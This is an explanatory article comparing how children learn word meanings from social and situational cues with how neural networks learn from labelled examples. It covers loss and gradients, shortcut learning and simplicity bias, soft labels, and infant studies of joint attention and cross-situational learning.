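# How People Learn from Social and Environmental Cues and How Neural Networks Learn from Labelled Examples

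## Two learners and what each is given to learn from

People and artificial neural networks can both learn to recognise kinds of things, such as animals, tools or letters, but they learn from different material. A young child learns what things are called largely from what other people say, where they look and what they do, and from the situation in which this happens. Developmental psychologists study this process under headings such as social learning and word learning. An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers. In the classic arrangement, called supervised learning, it learns from examples that people have labelled with the correct answer. Whether the child and the network acquire the same knowledge matters most when they meet something unlike what they learned from.

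### One animal, two learners

A two-year-old is at the zoo with a parent, who points at a stout, dark animal with a short, flexible snout and says, "Look, a tapir!" An engineer collects 1,000 photographs of tapirs, labels each one "tapir" and uses them to train a neural network. Both learners should end up with a concept of a tapir. A "concept" here is what a learner knows that lets it sort new cases, such as telling a tapir from a pig. This definition is deliberately minimal. It does not depend on whether the learner understands what a tapir is, and it applies equally well to a child and a program.

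The child hears the word once, in the middle of a sentence. The parent's outstretched arm and line of sight are social cues, things another person does that show a learner what matters. The animal moves, smells and has a definite size. The last few enclosures also held animals, so the new word probably names an animal too. The parent also had a reason to speak, most likely a belief that the child did not yet know the word. The child can also seek more information. In *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the developmental psychologist Laura Schulz argues that babies choose what to look at, for how long and when to look away, and that children ask questions and interpret gestures. But the child sees only one tapir, and nobody explains what the word covers. "Tapir" could name the species, this individual, its snout or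 the act of lying in mud.

The network receives each photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each picture comes with a label, the correct answer attached to a training example. The network receives the label as a position in a list, such as entry 37 of 100, so replacing "tapir" with "class 37" throughout would not change the training. This material is better than the child's in some respects, because the photographs show many individuals from many sides and in different light, and every photograph is labelled. But the photographs carry no record of who took them or why, or of which part of the picture the label refers to, and the network cannot ask for a view from behind.

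The 1,000 photographs also all have the same label, so a network can be right every time by outputting "tapir" for any input. The engineer needs photographs of other animals too, so suppose the collection holds 1,000 labelled photographs of each of 100 animals.

### Weights, loss and generalisation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network outputs for a given input. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first layers of an image network may respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper ones combine these into patterns such as faces or whole objects. The network learns these patterns during training, without anyone specifying them by hand.

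For the tapir network, the last layer outputs 100 probabilities, one for each animal, which add up to 1. Training needs a measure of how wrong these are, and the loss function provides it. A loss function is the number that training tries to reduce, and it measures how far outputs are from their targets. The usual choice for sorting tasks is

loss = −ln p(correct label),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Before training, the weights hold random values and each animal gets a probability of roughly 0.01, so the loss on a tapir photograph is about 4.6. If the probability for "tapir" rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

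The training program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The label is used at only one point in the calculation, to specify which of the 100 outputs should increase.

The network could reach a low loss on these photographs by memorising them, so the engineer keeps some out of training to check. The photographs used to adjust the weights are the training data, and those held back are the test data. Correct performance on cases not seen in training is called generalisation. The child faces the same kind of test when first seeing a tapir in a picture book.

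Examples alone do not determine how a learner should generalise. "Animal with a short trunk" may fit every tapir photograph in the collection, and so may "large dark shape against green leaves". A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples. In a network, the bias comes from the layout of the layers, the training procedure and the starting values of the weights. Animals inherit much of theirs. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no organism starts from a randomly initialised network. Inherited structure affects what an animal can learn, how fast and through which senses. A network that identifies tapirs by the leaves has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in training but fails in other conditions.

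The test data may not expose such a failure, because they come from the same collection and probably show the same leaves. Suppose a conservation group runs the network on pictures from an automatic camera in a forest at night. The images are grey, the animals are half out of the frame, and some are calves, which have pale stripes and spots that adult tapirs lack. Such a difference between the conditions of training and use is called distribution shift. Dupoux and colleagues, who call it domain mismatch, argue that a larger training set cannot remove the problem on its own, since real life keeps changing and producing rare cases.

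### Labels, hidden parts and rewards

The tapir network uses supervised learning, which trains on pairs of an input and a correct output. The method's main practical drawback is that someone has to produce the correct outputs, which is slow and expensive for millions of pictures.

Self-supervised learning avoids the need for hand labelling by making the targets out of the data. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) gives the standard examples, in which the training program leaves out part of a picture or a word of a sentence and the network has to predict the missing piece. In "the tapir has a short, flexible ___", the correct answer is "snout", the word removed from the original text. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large vision model trained at scale by self-supervised learning, without labels. Such a model may come to produce similar outputs for similar animals, but someone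 still has to supply a few labels or some text to connect those outputs to the name "tapir".

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts first and receives a reward afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the contrast with supervised learning in terms of what is missing: the learner never receives the correct action, and the reward it does receive may be late, rare, noisy or incomplete. If a network answers "pig" for a tapir and gets a reward of 0, the zero does not reveal that "tapir" would have earned a 1. Training aims to make the expected total reward as large as possible. In the usual formula this total is

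r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The reward can come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a computer program runs correctly, or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) classifies the method as a mixture of direct human judgements and a reusable evaluator built from those judgements.

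### How developers train a current model

A modern general-purpose model goes through all of this in sequence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) gives an unusually full account for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model released in 2026 that takes in text and images and writes text. Amounts are in tokens, which are the words, pieces of words or small image patches that the model processes one by one. The vision encoder turns an image into numbers the rest of the model can use.

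| Stage | Material | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, first stage | About 47 billion pairs of an image and a text from web pages | Whether the text belongs to the image |
| Vision encoder, second stage | 236 billion tokens of captions, charts, scanned text and similar data | The next token of the text |
| Pretraining of the whole model | 45 trillion tokens, with seven of plain text for each one of mixed text and images | The next token |
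| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests paired with good responses | The next token of the response |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, many of them generated automatically | A reward for the model's own attempt |
| Distillation | Text that the model itself produces | The outputs of a teacher model for that text |

Pretraining is the first, broad stage, usually on data without human labels, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The two have more in common than their names suggest. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes out the objective for each, and in both cases training maximises the probability of the correct next token given everything before it. This is the tapir network's loss again, added up over a text:

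loss = −[ln p(first token) + ln p(second token, given the first) + …].

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is summed over the response only, with the request taken as given. The arithmetic is therefore the same as in pretraining and in learning from labelled photographs, but the correct answer comes from a different source. For photographs it comes from a person who tagged the picture, in pretraining from the rest of the web page, and in fine-tuning from a response chosen as an example of good behaviour.

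Other developers follow much the same order, and DeepSeek calls its own post-training sequence standard. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on web documents, code, images and, for some versions, audio, followed by instruction tuning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers a larger model, adds video to the pretraining data and lists instruction, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data for post-training. Anthropic reports that it pretrained Claude Fable 5.1 on internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trained it to be a helpful assistant. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls mid-training. In this stage, the model trains on selected mathematics, science and code to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

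"Learning from labelled examples" is therefore a poor description of modern AI as a whole. It fits the network that sorts photographs into 100 animals, and engineers still build many such networks for single tasks. The closest equivalent in a general-purpose model is supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this as training on a smaller set of labelled pairs of instructions and responses, after pretraining has supplied most of the model's knowledge of language and facts.

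### Where the contrast blurs

The parent at the fence also supplied a label, as do picture books, museum signs and teachers who correct spelling. *The New Associationism* (2026) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as claiming that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." That is plausible for most of what an animal learns to do, since nobody gives a child the correct muscle commands for walking, but it is too strong for the names of things. A child who hears "tapir" while looking at a tapir has an input and a correct output. The child's case differs from the network's in everything that surrounded the word.

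Networks receive plenty of material that people produced for one another. The texts in the first row of the table are alt text, the short descriptions that people attach to images on web pages, chiefly for readers who cannot see them. Someone who wrote "tapir asleep at the zoo" was informing a human reader and unintentionally labelling a training example. Researchers disagree about what to call this. Dupoux and colleagues group training on images and text with learning from observation, alongside the way children work out word meanings across many situations. *Position* (2026), whose full title states that "unlabeled" does not equal "no human supervision", objects to the usual vocabulary because human choices enter supposedly unsupervised models through the data and the learning objectives. The objection is persuasive here because a network trained on alt text depends on millions of people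 having decided what in a picture was worth mentioning, even though they did not write for its benefit.

Preference data are more directly social, because people react to what the model has produced. Anthropic, for example, pays crowd workers to choose between outputs. Robots can also learn from people who steer them by remote control, so the recordings contain the movements the robots should make.

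People and neural networks still differ in who directs the learning. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or stop and imagine, and can switch between these without help. Dupoux and colleagues use this example to argue that current AI keeps the corresponding methods separate, and that engineers choose the data, the order of the stages and the rewards. They add that a model learns essentially nothing once it is in use. Its weights do normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again, but a large model can adapt its behaviour using examples that a user places in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. A user could describe a tapir to such a model, or show it one picture, and get sensible answers about the next picture without any change to the weights.

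The two-year-old also already knows dogs and cows and has followed many pointing fingers, whereas the network with random weights has no earlier experience. Comparing the child's one tapir with the network's 1,000 photographs therefore counts all of the network's learning but only the latest part of the child's. A pretrained network is more like the child in this respect, although it has usually been trained on far more words than any child hears.

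## What a network learns from labelled examples

A short formula gives the size of each change that training makes to a weight, and it shows how little a network can learn from a label.

### One training step

A simplified tapir network might sort photographs into tapirs, pigs and cows. Its earlier layers reduce each photograph to two numbers, called features, one for a long snout and one for green leaves. For one photograph of a tapir, the snout feature is 0.8 and the leaf feature is 1.0. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of features, and few have such a clear meaning.

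The last layer has one weight for each pair of a feature and an animal. It multiplies the features by these weights and adds up the results, which gives every animal a score. Suppose the scores are 1 for tapir, 2 for pig and 0 for cow. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(tapir) = e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.245.

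The network gives pig a probability of 0.665, tapir 0.245 and cow 0.090. The label is "tapir", so the loss from the previous section, usually called cross-entropy, is −ln 0.245 = 1.41.

The training program now needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For softmax and cross-entropy together, it is

gradient = (predicted probability − label) × feature,

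where the label counts as 1 for the correct animal and 0 for the others. Each weight then moves against its gradient:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from leaves to tapir rises by 0.1 × 0.755 × 1.0, or about 0.076. The weight from snout to tapir rises by 0.060, and the weights leading to pig and cow fall. If the same photograph goes through again, the network gives tapir a probability of 0.29 and the loss is 1.25. In a deep network, backpropagation passes the same errors back through the earlier layers, so the features change as well. Most training programs average the gradient over a small batch of examples before each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

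In this step, the weight for the leaves increased more than the weight for the snout because the number representing the leaves was larger. The formula contains a prediction, a label and a feature, but no term for why the label is right. Over many photographs, any feature that tends to accompany the word "tapir" will gain weight.

### Labels that mean nothing

The same arithmetic can also fit labels assigned at random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, with random ones, then trained standard image networks without changing any settings. The networks still learned to match every training picture to its random label. Fitting took longer to start but then converged quickly. On new pictures, such a network can only guess, because random labels contain no pattern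 to generalise.

On the textbook account of generalisation, a learner limited to simple rules cannot fit noise, so if it fits its training data, it has probably found a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) re-examines this argument. Networks that fit random labels are not limited to simple rules, yet the same networks do well on test data when trained on genuine labels. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain why they generalise, and the explanation must lie elsewhere in their inductive bias.

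### When the background beats the shape

Even a perfectly trained network can rely on the wrong feature. Suppose a network has to tell tapirs from pigs using two features, shape and background, and is trained on equal numbers of each animal. The animal's shape agrees with the label in 90% of the training photographs. In the rest, the animal is so badly placed that it looks like the other kind. The background, forest or farmyard, agrees with the label in 95% of the photographs. For each animal, the two features disagree with the label independently of each other.

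Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If the features are independent, this happens when each feature's weight equals the log-odds that it is right. Shape is right 9 times for each time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 9 = 2.20. Background is right 19 times for each time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 19 = 2.94. The network adds a feature's weight to the score if the feature indicates a tapir and subtracts it if the feature indicates a pig. The probability of "tapir" is then 1/(1 + e^−score).

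| Shape | Background | Share of training photographs | Probability given to the correct animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | 0.994 |
| Wrong | Right | 9.5% | 0.68 |
| Right | Wrong | 4.5% | 0.32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | 0.006 |

When background and shape conflict, the network's answer always matches the background, so its training accuracy is 95%. Now suppose the network is tested on images from a wildlife park where both animals appear equally often in front of both backgrounds. Its accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance, while a network that used shape alone would still get 90%. Its average loss rises to 0.79, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each animal a probability of 50% every time.

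Training would never have produced the shape-only network. The average loss on the training photographs is 0.12 with both features, 0.20 with background alone and 0.33 with shape alone, so gradient descent moves away from the shape-only solution, even though it would still have worked after the change. The two-feature case is extreme, because with more features several weaker ones can together outweigh the background. Training worked correctly here, and a statistician who had only these photographs and labels would choose the same weights.

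*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many real failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". Networks that recognised cows on grass failed on cows at the beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had picked up signs of which hospital a scan came from, such as a metal token in the image, and these helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more of it than others.

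They also built a toy case to show why ordinary testing misses the problem. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. A simple network learned to use location. It did well on test pictures arranged in the same way, but no better than random guessing when the stars and moons were in other positions. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used this shortcut.

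A network does not necessarily learn every shortcut available in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied a large collection of sentence pairs labelled according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In these pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). To test whether networks use such cues, they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a cue without changing the correct label, then measured how much a classifier's prediction changed. Of ten suspected cues, the language model BERT relied on nine and the similar RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both had been trained on the same pairs.

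### Why the easier feature comes first

The network relied on the background because it was the better predictor. Networks also rely on shortcuts when a better feature is available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones. A straight boundary based on the simple feature could separate the classes with 5% errors, while the complex features predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and misclassified 5% of new examples. A wide search over training settings did not change this.

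*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits another test from the same work, in which each input joined two pictures. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. None of the original networks used the vehicles, even with larger models or training on deliberately altered pictures. The 2026 work obtained networks that did, by treating the strongest components of what a network learns as its important features. The vehicles were therefore learnable, even though ordinary training had not produced networks that used them.

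This tendency to learn simple patterns first, and sometimes only those, is called simplicity bias. One cause is that the gradient, and therefore each weight's step, is proportional to the error, the gap between prediction and label. If an easy feature quickly raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.99, the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, and the updates that would help the network learn other features become fifty times smaller. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In its example, every member of a class has one telltale feature and only some have a second. The second is just as reliable a sign of the class, but the trained network is not confident about an example that has only the second. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a two-dimensional example in which shifting the training points slightly, so that a straight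 line could separate them, was enough to make a network stop using one of the two dimensions.

The size of a feature's values also matters, as it did for the leaves. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyses a shortcut with large values alongside a feature with smaller values that is always right. With ordinary training, the network still relies on the shortcut and memorises the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. A network that can fit random labels can therefore reach perfect training accuracy by learning "forest means tapir" and memorising the exceptions, which helps to hide the problem.

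*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, or roughly how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability can outweigh predictive power in a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input, but not in a purely linear network. Consistent with this, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks working on photographs used a few coarse patterns of light and dark, although the many fine patterns predicted the label better.

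It is unclear how general the bias towards simple patterns is. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) collects evidence that image networks pick up differences between class averages before subtler statistics, and that language models match the frequencies of single words and word pairs early in training. But it also raises the possibility that networks merely favour the most frequent patterns in the data, which tend to be simple. The bias also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised form of Muon, a newer method. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent learns the components of a task one by one, strongest first, while the Muon-like method learns them all at the same speed.

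More data can help, within limits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, where the total length is the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Adding a complex feature makes the rule longer, so it shortens the total only when there are enough examples. In the tapir case, adding shape to background reduces the loss by about 0.08 units per photograph. If the shape rule took 500 more units to describe, the total reduction would outweigh the extra length after roughly 6,300 photographs. The network should use background alone until then and both features afterwards, though it would still follow the background when the two conflict.

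### A proof for one small network

Researchers have mostly shown these effects by experiment or in simplified linear models. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed a non-linear network through ordinary training and proved that it favours the shortcut feature.

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive-or or XOR. Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which a network can read directly and which agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise. The XOR rule is always right, so this shortcut, unlike the forest background, is a less accurate predictor than the rule.

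The network has two layers with ReLUs and trains by stochastic gradient descent on fresh batches with binary cross-entropy loss. The proof requires small starting weights, a small learning rate, many units and large batches. Exceptions must also be very rare, with λ much smaller than 1/log d, so that their share shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. Under these conditions, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and to 0% on the exceptions after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

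At first, both the shortcut and the XOR signal grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that is larger by a factor of about √d. It soon determines nearly every prediction. The errors on ordinary examples then become tiny, and the growth of the XOR signal almost stops, which is gradient starvation again. In this phase the shortcut's weight changes at each step by approximately

learning rate × weight × (1 − λ − c),

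where c is the probability the network typically gives to the answer the shortcut indicates. Growth would stop when c reached 1 − λ. For a shortcut that fails 5% of the time, this corresponds to a score of ln 19 = 2.94, exactly the weight of the forest background.

The condition on λ limits how far the theorem applies to real data, where exceptions may be uncommon but not vanishingly rare. In simulations with 100 numbers per input, the XOR signal stayed suppressed when 10% of examples were exceptions. When the share was larger, the XOR signal eventually overtook the shortcut and the network classified both groups correctly, although the shortcut remained in a separate set of units.

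Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe the same early course of training. When they trained networks on coloured digits, the networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Their analysis seems to disagree with the previous account because it has small-batch training favouring the correct feature and full-batch training favouring the shortcut. But it assumes that the network already has a separate part for each feature, and it uses a different loss.

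### Where the shortcut sits

If a shortcut occupied one layer, engineers could replace that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for such a layer in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. For one of their three image collections, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. The digit was random in the clean version but indicated the category in nearly every picture in the skewed version. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on clean pictures and the others on skewed ones.

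The shortcut raised the error rate of a ResNet-18, a common image network, on clean test pictures from 4.3% after clean training to 25.3% after skewed training with the more visible digits. No single block accounted for all of the increase. The networks built up the shortcut mainly in the second to fifth blocks and dropped the useful features mostly in the last block.

Their measurements also show that the networks kept much of the useful information. With the most frequent skews, training only the last block on clean pictures removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors, and training everything except the last block on clean pictures removed at least 82%. A shortcut thus needs both earlier layers that make it easy to read and a final layer that relies on it. Where it builds up differs between datasets and kinds of network, so a single repair is unlikely to work for all of them.

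### Labels that record disagreement

A label can carry more information than a single correct answer. If 30 of 50 people call a blurred picture a cat and 20 call it a dog, the training program can use 0.6 and 0.4 as the label instead of 1 and 0. Such labels are called soft labels. The gradient formula stays the same, but training now stops raising the probability of "cat" when it reaches 0.6.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 for each, and called the result CIFAR-10H. They trained eight kinds of network on these pictures, with either soft or ordinary labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set where, for example, a zebra counted as a horse. The networks' probabilities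 improved more than their accuracy, and the networks were much less confident when wrong.

Later experiments support the second result more than the first. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of label on CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to include many that people disagreed about. Accuracy was 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with majority labels, a difference well within chance, but soft labels reduced the gap between the network's probabilities and people's answers by about a third. Soft labels did give better accuracy on one text task where each example had 100 human judgements (55.3% against 51.8%).

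Asking more people also corrects mistakes in the original labels, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the effect of these corrections from that of soft labels by also training on the new majority answer as an ordinary label. On artificially ambiguous digits, corrected labels added 9 to 15 points of accuracy for pictures on which everyone agreed, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. On ordinary handwritten digits, the gain was smaller, and nearly all of it came from soft labels. The main benefit was again in the probabilities for ambiguous pictures, and about six judgements per picture were enough. The networks were small and the images simple, so the numbers may not carry over to photographs.

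It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on human judgements. Label smoothing makes networks less overconfident without them, by moving a little probability from the correct answer to the others. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that soft-label studies usually leave out a comparison with this method. Peterson and colleagues did test a related automatic method, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Networks trained on human labels matched human uncertainty better, but for some networks the automatic method gave better probabilities on new pictures.

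None of these experiments tested whether soft labels prevent shortcuts, and there is reason to doubt that soft labels would help much. If a pig stands in plain view in a forest, all 50 people will say "pig", and the soft label will be identical to the ordinary one. Soft labels record how sure people were but not what they were looking at. They could still help indirectly, because people hesitate when the shape is unclear but not when the background is unusual.

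### People who get only labels

People and other animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of students who do well on a multiple-choice exam by memorising a chapter they don't understand. They also describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

The closest comparison between people and networks is *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad", with feedback after every answer. The bugs varied in body pattern, antennae and wings, and one feature gave the right answer for all but two of the eight possible bugs. For each participant, the researchers trained a small network on the same 240 trials.

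Among people who saw rules and exceptions mixed throughout, 48% were following the simple rule alone by the third of five blocks, and 25% had learned the exceptions as well. Accuracy on the exceptions in the first block was 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because people were applying the rule to them. The order of the examples made a large difference to how many had learned both by the end:

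| Order of examples | People who learned rule and exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65% | 51% |
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions withdrawn gradually | 19% | 29% |

Some of the resemblance between the networks and people is built in, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match average human accuracy. But they did not fit the strategies directly, and the networks still resembled people who had seen the examples in the same order more than people who had seen them in a different order.

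The objection is therefore largely right about the bias itself. Given only examples and correct answers, people also start with the simplest rule that mostly works, and many never get beyond it. This does not show that people are equally fragile in everyday recognition. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but that removing those surroundings harms people's accuracy much less than a network's. The bug task was also an unusual way for a person to learn, because participants had to discover for themselves which feature mattered. Someone could probably have spared them most of the 240 trials by pointing out the wings and the two exceptions.

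## How children use other people to find out what a word means

Pointing out the wings would help an adult in the bug task because the adult already knows what pointing is for and what a wing is. A child learning its first words knows less. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a stranger who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" and point at a scene with a rabbit in it. As with "tapir" at the zoo, the word could mean the whole animal, a part of it or something else in the scene. A word's referent is the thing it refers to on a given occasion, and the difficulty of identifying it is called the problem of reference. Pointing rules out some candidates but rarely leaves only one.

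In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) measured how hard it is to guess a word's meaning from what is visible when it is said in everyday life. They showed 37 adults muted 40-second videos of parents talking to infants aged 12 to 15 months, with a beep where the parent had said a common noun or verb. At least half the viewers guessed the word in only 7% of the 288 videos, and fewer than a third guessed it in 90%. The words in that 7% were all names of whole objects, such as "ball" or "bag". Older children would find the task easier because they would understand some of the surrounding sentence, which beginners would not.

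Parents also often talk about things that are not there. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from head-camera recordings that only about 16% of utterances refer to something visible at the time. Yet by one estimate children know 6,000 to 8,000 words at age six, which means they learn three or four a day from their first birthday.

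### Where the speaker is looking

Joint attention means that two people attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. Frank, Tenenbaum and Fernald (2012) explain that a child can use such moments to infer what a speaker is referring to, and so what the word means. But parents often name whatever a child is already looking at. In those cases, a child who attached every new word to the object they were looking at would be right without noticing the speaker.

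The psychologist Dare Baldwin separated these possibilities by varying whether the experimenter and the infant looked at the same toy. In follow-in labelling, the experimenter looked at and named the new toy the infant was already looking at. In discrepant labelling, the experimenter looked at and named a different toy, so an infant who relied only on its own view would attach the name to the wrong one.

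Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, tested 48 infants in both follow-in and discrepant labelling. Half of them then heard questions such as "Where's the peri?" The other half heard "Where's the one you like?", to check that infants were not just choosing a favourite. Infants aged 14 to 15 months did not form stable links between words and toys even in follow-in labelling. Those aged 16 to 17 months formed them in follow-in but not discrepant labelling, and only those aged 18 to 19 months did so in both. With three ages and two kinds of question, each group had only about eight infants, so these age boundaries are approximate. MacDonald (2017), citing Baldwin, puts the preference for the speaker's toy as early as 16 months.

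In 1996 Baldwin and colleagues went further. They found that 18-month-olds who heard an excited voice say a new word while they were looking at a new toy did not learn the word as the toy's name if the speaker was not looking at the toy. The children had heard the word while attending to the toy, which is all that the simplest kind of association requires.

### Assumptions about words, and fast mapping

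A child can follow a speaker's gaze to a rabbit, but the gaze doesn't show whether a new word means the rabbit, its ears or its fur. Children seem to assume that a new word names a whole object. Adults have the same bias, even in laboratory tasks where nearly all the new words name properties. Once children have learned a name for an object, they tend to extend it to other things of the same shape, which is called the shape bias.

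Children also act as if each thing has only one name, an effect called mutual exclusivity. Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues describe the standard test in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*. A child who sees a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and hears "Where's the dax?" will usually choose the gadget. The child may be following a rule about words, or may be reasoning that the speaker would probably have said "cup" to ask for the cup.

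Such assumptions let a child learn something about a word from a single use, which psychologists call fast mapping. In the classic demonstration, by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett in 1978, an adult casually asked three- and four-year-olds at nursery school to fetch the "chromium" tray, which was olive green, and contrasted it with a tray in a colour they could name. Weeks later, some of the children still knew something about the word, such as that it named a colour.

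Children find it easier to pick the right object for a new word than to remember later which object the word names. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, describe an experiment by Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson in which 24-month-olds heard eight new words and picked the right object for each. Five minutes later, the same children could not identify the objects. They could have found each object by ruling out the familiar ones, without storing a link between the object and the word.

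### Evidence from many situations

A learner can also leave a word's meaning undecided and wait for more evidence. Suppose a child hears "bat" and "ball" while looking at a bat and a ball, then "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog. The child can't tell from either scene alone what "ball" means, but only the ball was present both times. Cross-situational learning means working out a word's meaning from what tends to be present across many uses of it.

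Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested whether infants can learn which word goes with which object by tracking how often they occur together. They tested 28 infants aged 12 months and 27 aged 14 months, using six made-up words and six brightly coloured shapes. Each of 30 slides showed two shapes for four seconds while a loudspeaker played their two words, with no indication of which word went with which shape. Each word occurred ten times, always with its own shape on the screen and with any other shape only about twice. The infants sat on their mothers' laps, and the mothers kept their eyes shut so that they could not hint at the answers.

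After less than four minutes of this, the infants heard one word at a time with two shapes in view. Of the 55 infants, 46 looked longer on average at the right shape. At each age, the preference was reliable for four of the six words. Infants can thus learn the names of several things at once without social cues, at least when only two objects are in view and the word always accompanies its referent.

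The result has proved fragile. In *Visual attention is not enough*, Smith and Yu later changed only the order of the slides, keeping the same words, shapes and number of pairings. One shape now stayed in place for five slides in a row while the other kept changing. As a group, 48 infants no longer looked reliably longer at the right shapes. Individually, 19 of them did, when chance would have produced about one. At 12 months, these learners understood an average of 102 words, according to their parents, compared with 53 for the others. At 14 months, the averages were 181 and 107. Yet the two groups had spent about the same time looking at the right shapes just after hearing the words, so exposure to the right statistics was evidently not enough for learning.

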